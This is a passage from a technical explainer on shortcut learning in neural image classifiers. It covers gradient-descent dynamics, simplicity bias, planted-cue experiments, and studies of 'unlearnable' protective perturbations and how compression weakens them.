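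For the 200 mugs and bowls in the held-out test, the bound is 1.5 per cent. Showing that an error rate is as low as the 3.7 in a million calculated earlier would take about 800,000 pictures classified without a mistake.

The examples also have to be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had to account for many children receiving the treatment several times, because a child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again. Similarly, if the 200 held-out pictures show only ten different objects, and the classifier is either right about every picture of an object or wrong about every one, then $n$ is 10 and the upper bound rises to 26 per cent.

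Even a very low bound doesn't show which feature the classifier used, because the bound is calculated only from the number of examples and the number of mistakes. A rule based on brightness and a rule based on shape get the same bound if both score 200 out of 200. The thousand photographs also provide only a single comparison, between two sessions, for judging whether bowls are generally brighter than mugs.

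## Why does training find differences in the mean first?

A brightness rule and a shape rule can both match the labels of the thousand mugs and bowls perfectly, so which rule a classifier learns depends on the training procedure. Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which improves a classifier in many small steps. In the simplest case, the first step depends only on the average picture of each class.

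### The first step

A classifier's errors are measured by a formula called the *loss*. Each step of gradient descent makes the small change to the weights that reduces the loss fastest. A step is easiest to follow in *logistic regression*, which takes a weighted total of the pixels, as a simple perceptron does. For a picture with pixels $x$, the total is $f = w^\top x$, where $w$ holds the weights. The estimated probability that the picture belongs to the class labelled $+1$, rather than the class labelled $-1$, is $1/(1+e^{-f})$.

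The usual loss for a picture with label $y$ is the *cross-entropy*, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. It falls fastest when the weights move in the direction

$$\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

If all the weights start at zero, then $f = 0$ for every picture, and the denominator is always 2. Each picture labelled $+1$ therefore adds half of its own pixel values to the step, and each picture labelled $-1$ subtracts half of its own. Averaged over two classes of equal size, the weights after the first step are

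$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average pictures of the two classes and $\eta$ is a number that sets the size of the step.

If the classes differ on average only by an offset of $\delta$ in every pixel, a single training step sets all the weights to $\eta\delta/4$. The classifier's output is then a constant times the sum of the pixels, so it depends only on the picture's total brightness. Developers often subtract the average of the whole dataset from each picture before training, which puts the threshold of zero halfway between the classes. The classifier then assigns each picture to the class whose average it resembles more. This rule was nearly perfect in the earlier example with a shift of 2 grey levels.

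A feature that doesn't show up in the class averages contributes nothing to this step, however informative it is. Suppose half the mugs are light objects on a dark table and half are dark objects on a light table, and the same is true of the bowls. Both average pictures could then be a flat grey, even though the outline of every object is easy to see. Shape can also show up in the averages, as it does for centred handwritten digits, so a difference in the mean is not always a difference in brightness.

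### Twenty-one times faster

The first step gives the direction in which learning begins. How long the rest takes is easiest to calculate for a linear model with squared loss, $\tfrac12(y - w^\top x)^2$. After centring, let each pixel equal $+\delta/2$ in one class and $-\delta/2$ in the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The speed of learning depends on the second-moment matrix of the inputs,

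$$C = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \frac{\delta^2}{4}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \sigma^2 I,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $d$ ones and $I$ is the identity matrix. An *eigenvector* of $C$ is a pattern of pixels that the matrix only stretches, and its *eigenvalue* is the amount of stretching. With small steps, the gap between the weight on such a pattern and its final value shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue.

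The pattern in which all pixels rise and fall together has the eigenvalue $d\delta^2/4 + \sigma^2$, and every pattern at right angles to it has the eigenvalue $\sigma^2$. With $d = 50{,}176$, $\delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 50$, the eigenvalues are 52,676 and 2,500, so the model learns its brightness weight about 21 times faster than its weight in any other direction. When the brightness weight is 95 per cent of the way to its final value, the other weights are only 13 per cent of the way to theirs. The other directions contain only noise in this example, but in real pictures they would also include faint traces of shape, which the model would learn at close to the slower rate.

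The lead depends heavily on picture size. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the same offset gives a ratio of only 1.4. Doubling the offset in the larger pictures raises the ratio to 81.

A feature can have a large eigenvalue without being useful. If overall brightness also varies within each class, with a standard deviation of $\tau = 20$, the first eigenvalue becomes $d(\delta^2/4 + \tau^2) + \sigma^2$, or about 20 million. The brightness weight then converges about 8,000 times faster than the others, but to a value about 380 times smaller than before, because brightness now predicts the class poorly. Gradient descent is unstable if $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so strong variation in brightness also forces the model to take smaller steps, which slows learning in every other direction.

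### Gradient starvation

Learning a shortcut also slows the learning of other features. In the formula for the first step, the denominator $1+e^{yf}$ is 2 at the start of training. Once brightness alone gives every picture an output of 5 in favour of the right class, the denominator is about 149. Each picture then contributes about 75 times less to the next step than it did at the start, and this reduction applies to all of its features, including shape.

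Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When neither coordinate alone separated the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both and drew a curved boundary between them. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different network design and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this.

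They also defined the effect exactly. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a network that behaves like a linear model and is trained with cross-entropy, when two features overlap slightly in the same examples and one is stronger. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had introduced the term for a related case, in which a feature found in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature found in only some of them.

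Starvation can help when the dominant feature stays reliable, because a network that neglects weaker features has fewer chances to overfit. The network can also still learn the weaker features, though slowly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks given an easy cue and a hard one together do learn the hard one.

### From the mean to the covariance

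These calculations describe linear models, but modern image networks, which are far from linear, tend to learn in the same order. They first use differences between the classes in the mean, then differences in the covariance, and only later *higher-order statistics*, which describe relations among three or more pixels. Researchers call this tendency the *distributional simplicity bias*.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) first worked out the order in which a single artificial neuron learns a dataset's statistics. Two of the neuron's inputs placed each example in one of two rectangles, one for each class, and the other inputs were noise. A straight line could separate the rectangles perfectly. The neuron's weights first pointed along the difference between the class means. They then turned towards Fisher's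 linear discriminant, which also takes the covariance into account, and finally towards the perfect line. The neuron's rule was a straight line throughout, but it came to depend on more of the data's statistics.

The update can be written as a series in powers of the neuron's output. The first term contains only the class means, the second adds the covariance, and later terms add relations among more inputs. While the output is small, the early terms dominate, so training finds differences in the mean first.

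No such calculation was available for deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues used three sets of artificial pictures, each imitating the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset more closely than the last. They made the first two sets and took the third from earlier work by other researchers. They trained a ResNet18 on each set, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

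| Training pictures | What they preserve of each class | Steps for which the network kept up with one trained on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from a normal distribution | mean and covariance only | about 50 |
| Pictures from a generative adversarial network | some higher-order statistics too | about 1,000 |
| Pictures from a diffusion model | more of the higher-order statistics | about 2,000 |

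Each step used 128 pictures, so the network had trained on about 6,400 before anything beyond the mean and covariance affected its accuracy. Two-layer networks, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer also learned in this order.

Refinetti and colleagues tested whether the order comes from the random weights with which training usually begins. Such weights could explain it because adding up many inputs with random weights blurs their finer structure, just as averaging pixels does. When they repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network learned faster but in the same order.

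Networks with equal accuracy in this experiment might still be using different features. The figure of 50 steps applies to the mean and covariance together, so it doesn't show that the mean comes first.

### Swapping the averages

A later experiment addressed both weaknesses by training on real pictures and editing the test pictures. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, gave pictures of one class the low-order statistics of another. The simplest edit of this kind subtracts the average picture of the old class and adds that of the new one:

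$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{old}} + \mu_{\text{new}}.$$

For the mugs and bowls, this would mean making every mug about 40 levels lighter. The researchers used three more careful versions: one kept pixel values within the permitted range, another matched the full distribution of values at each pixel, and a third changed both the mean and the covariance. In an image of a dog edited to match the pixel values of the goldfish class, the dog was still easy to recognize, though its fur was slightly redder and the grass slightly darker.

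If the edit had no effect, a trained network would give the new class far less than 10 per cent of the time, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. Early in training, every network the researchers tested gave it substantially more often than that. When they matched the distribution at each pixel, which mainly changes the mean, the effect lasted from about step 16 to step 4,096 and peaked around step 512. When they changed the mean and covariance, a ConvNeXt network gave the new class for more than 40 per cent of the pictures around step 1,024. The effect then faded well before training ended at step 65,536, and the rate often fell below that of guessing.

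Belrose and colleagues also tested the networks on random pictures that preserved only chosen statistics of each class. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on pictures that matched only the pixel averages than on pictures that also matched the covariance. This is more direct evidence that networks learn the mean first. Early in training, some networks on some datasets even did better on pictures whose pixels were drawn independently than on real ones. Network size made little difference.

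The later decline shows that most of these networks stopped relying on low-order statistics once they had learned something better. But there was little decline on MNIST, where the mean and covariance are enough to produce recognisable digits. A network is less likely to stop relying on the first statistics it learns if they already solve the task, and a brightness offset that separates the classes perfectly is an extreme case.

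The same order appears outside image classification. In text, the frequency of each word or word fragment corresponds to the mean, and the frequency of pairs corresponds to the covariance. Belrose and colleagues found that language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters matched the frequencies of single words or fragments first and those of pairs later. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard* (2026) reports the same order in image generators. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still presents it as an established finding.

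### Training without a difference in the mean

If networks learn differences in the mean first, removing those differences should slow learning. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this with two methods of editing a dataset. LEACE changes the pictures as little as possible while giving all the classes the same mean, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer. QLEACE gives the classes the same mean and covariance, so classifiers that also use products of two pixels can't do better either.

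To measure difficulty, Quirke and Belrose trained each network on larger and larger portions of the data and added up its losses on held-out pictures. A low total, called the *description length*, means that the network learned from few examples. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with standardised pixels:

| Network | Unedited | Equal means (LEACE) | Equal means and covariances (QLEACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
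| Fully connected network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Every network found learning harder when the means were equal, and widening the networks did not help. The effect was about 19 per cent for the fully connected network but only 2 per cent for ConvNeXt, which is within the margin of error. Differences in the mean therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it, and advanced image networks seem to depend on them least.

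QLEACE removed information, yet it made the task three times easier for ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. For roughly the first 16 passes through the data, the ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned more slowly than with any other edit. Then their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited pictures.

Erasure with QLEACE left a trace of its own. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a set of pictures fills a box with one dimension per pixel. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, because each class starts with a different covariance. The resulting boxes have the same mean and covariance but different edges, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to tell them apart. This new shortcut is useless for classifying new pictures, because applying QLEACE to a picture requires already knowing its class. A variant that transforms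 every picture in the same way avoids this problem but leaves some of the covariance differences in place.

### Shortcuts and eigenvalues

The calculation that gave a ratio of 21 has a more general form that applies to extremely wide networks. The *neural tangent kernel* describes how a training step on one picture changes a network's output for another. In an extremely wide network, this kernel stays nearly constant during training, so the network learns like the linear model above. Each of a set of functions, called *eigenfunctions*, has its own eigenvalue, which determines how fast the network learns that function.

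Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to data that fall into clusters. Let cluster $k$ contain a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. For a linear network, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$. Two equal clusters at $\pm\delta/2$ per pixel give 52,676 and 2,500 again. The formula also covers imperfect shortcuts. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear on water, they form a large cluster, which raises the eigenvalue of the background.

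Speed would matter less if slower features eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues showed that they may not. When the cluster means are at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose one cluster contains 47.5 per cent of the examples, another contains 2.5 per cent, and the means have length 1. If the variance within each cluster is also 1, the large cluster's direction ends up with about 13 times the weight of the small one's. If the examples within each cluster are identical, the two weights are equal. The shortcut stays dominant after training because the examples within each cluster vary.

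Gradient starvation can explain only part of the bias towards the shortcut. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger outputs on pictures the network already classifies correctly, and Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty on large outputs as a remedy. Lim and colleagues proved that as this penalty grows, a linear network's solution approaches the one for squared loss, which still favours the shortcut. A different loss might therefore weaken the bias without removing it.

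In experiments with a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces, shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel better than the true labels did. This is weaker evidence than the proofs, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, and a network's kernel tends to adapt to what the network learns. The theory assumes a linear network and clusters whose means have similar lengths.

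A kernel that stays constant also leaves out changes in the network's features during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models these changes as a competition between two parts of a network, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. In this model, training favours the shortcut when each step uses the whole dataset and the intended feature when each step uses a small random batch. In experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the pictures increased it. But the model assumes that the two parts exist and work separately.

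### Can more data move a network off a shortcut?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule and the extra information needed to resolve any uncertainty the rule leaves about the labels. If the rule takes $L$ bits to describe and leaves $h$ bits of uncertainty per label, the description of $N$ labels is $L + Nh$ bits long.

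With few examples, a short rule needs fewer bits in total, even if it is often wrong. Suppose a brightness rule takes 100 bits and is right 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 10,000 bits and is right 99 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.08. The shape rule needs fewer bits in total only after about 25,500 examples. More data can therefore move a network off a simple shortcut, but only if the shortcut makes mistakes. When brightness classifies every picture correctly, as it does for the mugs and bowls, the shape rule needs more bits however many examples there are.

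More data can also do harm by leading networks to switch to a shortcut. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version of the task, a column of pixels at the edge of the image contained one of many watermarks, which were better predictors than the digit but took many examples to learn. The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

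However, the theory does not explain why brightness is simple. Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ from how quickly a network learns a rule, much as Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty, so they assume that easy features have an advantage. The eigenvalues offer a reason for that advantage. The theory also treats each rule as using a separate feature, whereas real networks shift gradually from one feature to another.

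### Is the bias in the data?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a different possibility in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training. Networks may just favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and simple patterns may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) make the related argument that nobody can explain why networks do well on new pictures without considering the structure of the pictures.

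Some evidence for this comes from *Representation biases* (2025), which reports that making a feature more common in the data changes which features a network learns first. The size of the head start in the brightness example also comes entirely from the data, since the ratio of 21 depends on the number of pixels, the offset and the noise.

But frequency alone cannot explain why training finds differences in the mean first. A feature that leaves the class averages equal contributes nothing to the first step of logistic regression, even if it is present in every picture. When a constant offset and a difference in shape both appear in all the pictures, training still finds the offset first.

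Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separated the two influences. They broke pictures into waves. The strengths of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and their positions determine edges and other higher-order structure. A small network learning to distinguish close-ups of cotton and lace used the strengths first and the positions later. The researchers then proved that if the classes differ only in the positions, and the inputs have no other structure, a single neuron needs at least on the order of $N^3$ examples to tell them apart, where $N$ is the number of pixels. That is about 17 million examples for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

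Real photographs are easier to learn from because their coarse waves are much stronger than their fine ones. Ricci and colleagues showed that this pattern can reduce the number of examples needed to roughly $N$, even when it is identical in both classes and so gives no clue to the label. The learner favours simple statistics on its own, but the structure of the data determines how long it takes to learn more complex ones.

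## What do networks learn when a shortcut is planted on purpose?

A network that has learned differences in the mean could still learn the intended feature. To see whether it does, researchers plant a shortcut by adding a cue that predicts the label. They train a network on the altered data, then test it on examples in which they have changed the cue. Because they added the cue themselves, they know what it is and can change it without changing anything else.

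Researchers can keep the cue in the test examples, as in an ordinary held-out test, or they can remove it. But examples without the cue may look unlike anything in the training data, and a network could fail on them for that reason alone. Shuffling the cue avoids this problem. For the mugs and bowls, researchers would add the same amount to every pixel in a photograph so that its mean brightness matched that of another photograph chosen at random. Every mean brightness in the test would also have occurred in training, but it would no longer predict the object.

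Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, turned the shuffled test into a measure called *randomised accuracy*. Let $S$ be one feature, or a group of features, and let $S^c$ be the rest of the input. The $S$-randomised accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$P\big(f(\tilde{x}^{S},\, x^{S^c}) = y\big),$$

where $x^{S^c}$ and the label $y$ come from one example and $\tilde{x}^{S}$ comes from another, drawn at random. With two equally common classes, a network that relies only on $S$ has an $S$-randomised accuracy of 50 per cent, while randomising $S^c$ makes no difference to it.

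### One cut-off or four

Shah and colleagues measured how simple a feature is, without training a network on it, by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A *linear* feature needs one piece. In their data, its values ran from −1 to −0.1 in one class and from 0.1 to 1 in the other, so a single cut-off separated the classes. The mean intensity of the mugs and bowls is also a linear feature. A *five-slab* feature has five zones along the number line that alternate between the two classes, so it needs four cut-offs, and a seven-slab feature needs six.

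In the main artificial dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and measured how well the outputs ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear feature reduced the score from 1 to about 0.5. Randomising the other 49 left the score at 1 and hardly changed the outputs, so the networks were about as confident even when those 49 features were no longer consistent with the one they used.

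The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100 per cent accuracy from the same number of examples. Increasing the number of slab features to 249 did not make a network use them, and neither did using other optimisers or activation functions, or adding dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting.

Differences in the mean explain part of this result. The slabs are symmetrical around zero, so a slab feature has the same mean in both classes, and the researchers chose the proportions so that its variance was the same too. Only the linear feature differed between the classes in the statistics that networks learn first. But a second dataset had one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, none of which differed between the classes in mean or variance. The networks still used only the five-slab feature, so their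 preference for simpler features doesn't depend entirely on differences in these statistics.

### Digits and vehicles

For a version with pictures, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class paired a zero with a car, and every picture in the other paired a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four classified new ones perfectly. The ranking score stayed at 1.00 when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the pictures, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when they shuffled the digits. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs. Two other choices of digits and objects gave the same result.

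The digit is simple only by analogy with the artificial data, since nobody counted the pieces in the boundary needed to classify it. These networks could also predict the label slightly more accurately from the digit than from the photograph, so this experiment alone can't show whether they relied on the digit because it was simpler or because it was more predictive.

### A cue that is wrong one time in twenty

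In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature, so that a rule based on it could be right at most 95 per cent of the time, and combined it with 49 seven-slab features that were always right. A network that used any of the slabs could have scored 100 per cent. Instead, six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94 and 95 per cent on new examples, and about 50 per cent when the linear feature was randomised. Each network's results were the best from 180 combinations of training settings. The 40,000 training examples were enough to learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent.

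The networks scored over 98 per cent on the training examples, so they had memorised many of the cases that the linear feature got wrong. A planted cue can thus lower even the held-out score, which shortcuts usually leave intact. The result also suggests that more data will not always move a network off an imperfect shortcut. By the reasoning of Marty and colleagues, the noisy feature leaves one label in ten undecided, and specifying those labels takes 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Avoiding those 4,000 bits does not justify a rule whose description is longer by more than that.

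Two standard ways of making networks more reliable also failed. One is an *ensemble*, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks in the hope that they make different mistakes. This worked when all the features were equally simple, because the networks happened to learn different ones. A single network was about 75 per cent accurate, and a group of ten scored some 20 points higher. When one feature was simpler but noisier than the rest, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so the group did no better than one network.

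*Adversarial training* trains a network on examples that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors. On the digits and vehicles, it raised accuracy on such pictures from almost zero to at least 98 per cent, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still did not use the vehicles. Their table for this experiment appears to be mislabelled, because it gives accuracies near 50 per cent for randomised vehicles, which would mean that the networks depended on the vehicles. The numbers fit the reported finding only if the digits were randomised.

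### When does theory predict total neglect?

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up using almost only the linear feature, but their proof covers only a dataset with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and random noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Their proof assumes that a single cut-off on one feature separates the classes with a sufficiently wide gap, that no other feature meets this condition, and that the features vary independently within each class. If training then converges, an extremely wide network with one hidden layer depends on that one feature alone, no matter how many others could also be used to tell the classes apart.

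A brightness offset that separates the classes perfectly could meet the first condition. The others are harder to satisfy with photographs, because neighbouring pixels vary together and shape often leaves some trace in the average picture of a class. Unlike a slab, shape may therefore not be hidden from a linear rule.

Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in real pictures. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network to classify photographs of landbirds and waterbirds from these descriptions. The small network was 91.9 per cent accurate, but it depended almost entirely on three directions in the space of these descriptions. Swapping the components along those three directions between pictures reduced accuracy to 62.5 per cent, while swapping everything else left it at 91.5 per cent. A second network trained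 without the three directions still did well, so the rest of the description also contained useful information. This extends the finding to natural features, but only for the last stage of a classifier whose other layers were already trained.

The theory is less complete when no straight line can separate the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that if a two-layer network starts from very small weights, its important neurons soon gather around a few directions that depend on the data rather than on the number of neurons. For one family of datasets, in which one class lies at both ends of one axis and the other class at both ends of another, they showed that the network eventually keeps only these directions. This last result relies on an assumption about a network of four neurons, which they supported with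 simulations but did not prove.

They also repeated the experiment with digits and photographs, using all ten classes and a ResNet-18. After training, they broke the link between digit and photograph and fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last layer to test what it still contained. This classifier identified the digit about 99 per cent of the time, but the object in the photograph at most 45 per cent of the time, compared with around 90 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so a network can retain some information about a feature it does not use in its answers. With one way of fitting the classifier, accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points late in training, as the theory suggests, but with another it did not fall.

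### Can a convolutional network read brightness?

None of these cues was a difference in brightness, but a convolutional network could also learn to use one. It learns its own filters, and these can add up neighbouring pixels instead of comparing them. The edge filters that convolutional networks are best known for remove a constant offset, as the Laplacian did in the Philco tank detector.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, tested this with a task in which brightness was the intended feature. Each picture had a uniform grey circle on a black background, partly covered by 50 to 70 small squares of random brightness. The label depended only on the circle's grey level. Telling dark from light would have been "trivial", so they split the grey scale into bands of 30 levels and divided the bands among three classes. One class, for instance, included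 circles with levels of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240.

A network with four convolutional layers, trained on 250,000 pictures, was 98.2 per cent accurate, compared with a base rate of 35.3 per cent. The researchers then trained networks on pictures with scrambled pixels, which destroyed the circle. The larger network still reached 97.6 per cent, but a smaller one fell from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent, so shape had helped the smaller network find the relevant pixels.

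The scrambled task is solvable because the circle covers between about 800 and 5,500 of the 16,384 pixels, far more than any one square, so its grey level is usually the most common after black. This is a global feature, but it differs from mean intensity, which also depends on the circle's size. Separating two classes by a single threshold on the mean is much easier than the scrambled task, so a convolutional design does not protect against a brightness shortcut.

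### Does the type of network matter?

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three types of network on the same planted cue. In four standard datasets, they put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels into every training picture, at a different place for each class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the patch and much worse on pictures without it. The gap was largest for *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into tiles and compare the tiles. It was smaller for *multilayer perceptrons*, in which every neuron of one layer connects to every neuron of the next, and smallest for convolutional networks.

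*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a short version of the paper, adds a comparison of transformers with and without *positional encodings*, the signals that mark where each tile belongs. Its abstract and results contradict each other. According to the abstract, transformers without these encodings are especially likely to ignore the real content of the picture. According to the results and conclusion, transformers with the encodings are the most susceptible, and those without are close to convolutional networks. The second claim is more plausible, because the cue was the patch's position, which a transformer can hardly use without positional encodings. The longer paper doesn't include this comparison, so it can't settle the matter.

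This ranking should not be applied to brightness. The same white patch appeared in every class, so mean brightness gave little or no clue to the class. The convolutional networks probably did best because their filters treat all positions alike. Suhail and colleagues describe a second cue, a change in the brightness of one region, but report no separate results for it.

When the cue is a texture, the difference between network designs almost disappears. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), small networks learned to name four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a convolutional network was right 5.6 per cent of the time and a transformer 3.8 per cent. Both did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing because they usually named the shape that went with the texture.

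Training settings can also matter. Suhail and Sethi found that a higher *learning rate* (larger steps in gradient descent) and longer training each increased reliance on the patch. A low rate may therefore only delay the shortcut, because a network that takes smaller steps has made less progress when training stops. Shah and colleagues tried settings that included learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3 and up to 10 million steps, and none made the networks use the slabs.

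Early training had a larger effect in the texture experiment. After first training on shapes with random textures, the convolutional network later classified 81.2 per cent of the conflicting pictures correctly. Shah and colleagues found weaker protection when they started with a network that already classified perfectly using slabs. After further training on data that included a linear feature, the network came to rely on that feature too.

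### Photographs made unlearnable

Some people plant shortcuts to keep others from using their data. Companies collect photographs from the internet to train image networks, often without permission. Before publishing a photograph, its owner can add a faint pattern that predicts the photograph's class. A network trained on these pictures learns the patterns and then fails on ordinary photographs, which have none. Researchers call such pictures *unlearnable examples*, and the method an *availability attack*, because it makes the data unavailable for training.

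Early methods computed the patterns with long optimisations that involved training neural networks. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined the patterns from five such methods and found them almost linearly separable. A linear classifier given only the patterns fitted 100 per cent of the labels for four methods and 91.5 per cent for the fifth. The same kind of classifier fitted 49.9 per cent of the labels when given the original photographs.

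To test whether separability made the patterns work, Yu and colleagues made new ones without any optimisation. For each class, they drew random points clustered around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, then converted the points into faint image patterns. The new patterns worked as well as the old ones, and took seconds to make for ImageNet instead of dozens of hours. A class-dependent offset is an even simpler pattern of the same kind.

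Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used only a linear classifier to design patterns that changed no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They also tested networks trained with various patterns by adding patterns from random training pictures to unrelated photographs. A network trained with their own method predicted the pattern's class 96 per cent of the time. The figure was about 94 per cent with Yu and colleagues' patterns but only 18 per cent with one older method, so networks may not learn every kind of pattern as directly.

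The protection is easy to weaken. JPEG compression saves space by discarding faint detail, which includes much of the pattern, while the objects stay recognisable. Converting the pictures to greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs for a ResNet-18 trained on protected pictures, where a lower figure means better protection and 10 per cent is chance:

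| Pattern in the training pictures | No counter-measure | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Error-minimising noise (an early optimised method) | 25% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns | 24% | 83% | 35% | 79% |
| Self-ensemble protection (a slower optimised method) | 9% | 10% | 83% | 82% |
| Liu and colleagues' linear patterns | 13% | 17% | 51% | 77% |

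Strong compression thus defeats all four methods, but it lowers accuracy on unprotected pictures by about 7 points. Adversarial training works too. At a moderate setting, it brought a network trained on Liu and colleagues' patterns to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent on clean pictures. It failed on the digits and vehicles, probably because the digits were too conspicuous for small alterations to hide. Liu and colleagues argue that their method still has practical value because adversarial training takes a lot of computing time.

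The patterns also protect only the pictures that contain them. A network trained on the 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 that was left clean reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, and adding the protected 60 per cent made almost no difference. An owner can thus keep particular photographs from being useful, but can't stop a company from training an accurate network if it has enough other photographs.

Protection may not carry over to other tasks either. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a network on protected pictures to do several tasks at once, including classifying scenes, estimating depth and dividing pictures into regions. The protective patterns did little harm to its performance. The researchers suggest this is because most such patterns consist of simple features tied to class labels, which are of little use except for classification.

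### Availability and predictivity

Suhail and Sethi summarise an explanation from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, a 2024 paper by Hermann and colleagues, in which a network's reliance on a feature depends on both *predictivity* (how reliably the feature indicates the label) and *availability* (how easily the network can extract it from the input). A network may rely on a more available feature instead of a more predictive one, as Shah and colleagues' networks did when they used the noisy linear feature instead of 49 perfectly predictive ones.

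To explain why networks tend to use a feature, its availability must be measured separately from that tendency. One measure is the number of pieces in the decision boundary. Another, from a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, is how readable the feature is from an untrained network. According to Shah and colleagues, the study found that training can increase reliance on features that are already partly readable before training.

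The number of pieces can't be the whole of availability, though, because two linear features can differ greatly in how fast a network learns them. An offset of one grey level in a blank border, for instance, predicts the label even better than an offset of 2 levels across a whole noisy picture. But a linear model learns a cue at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue. For the earlier example of 892 border pixels with a standard deviation of 2, the eigenvalue is

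$$892 \times \frac{1^2}{4} + 2^2 = 227.$$

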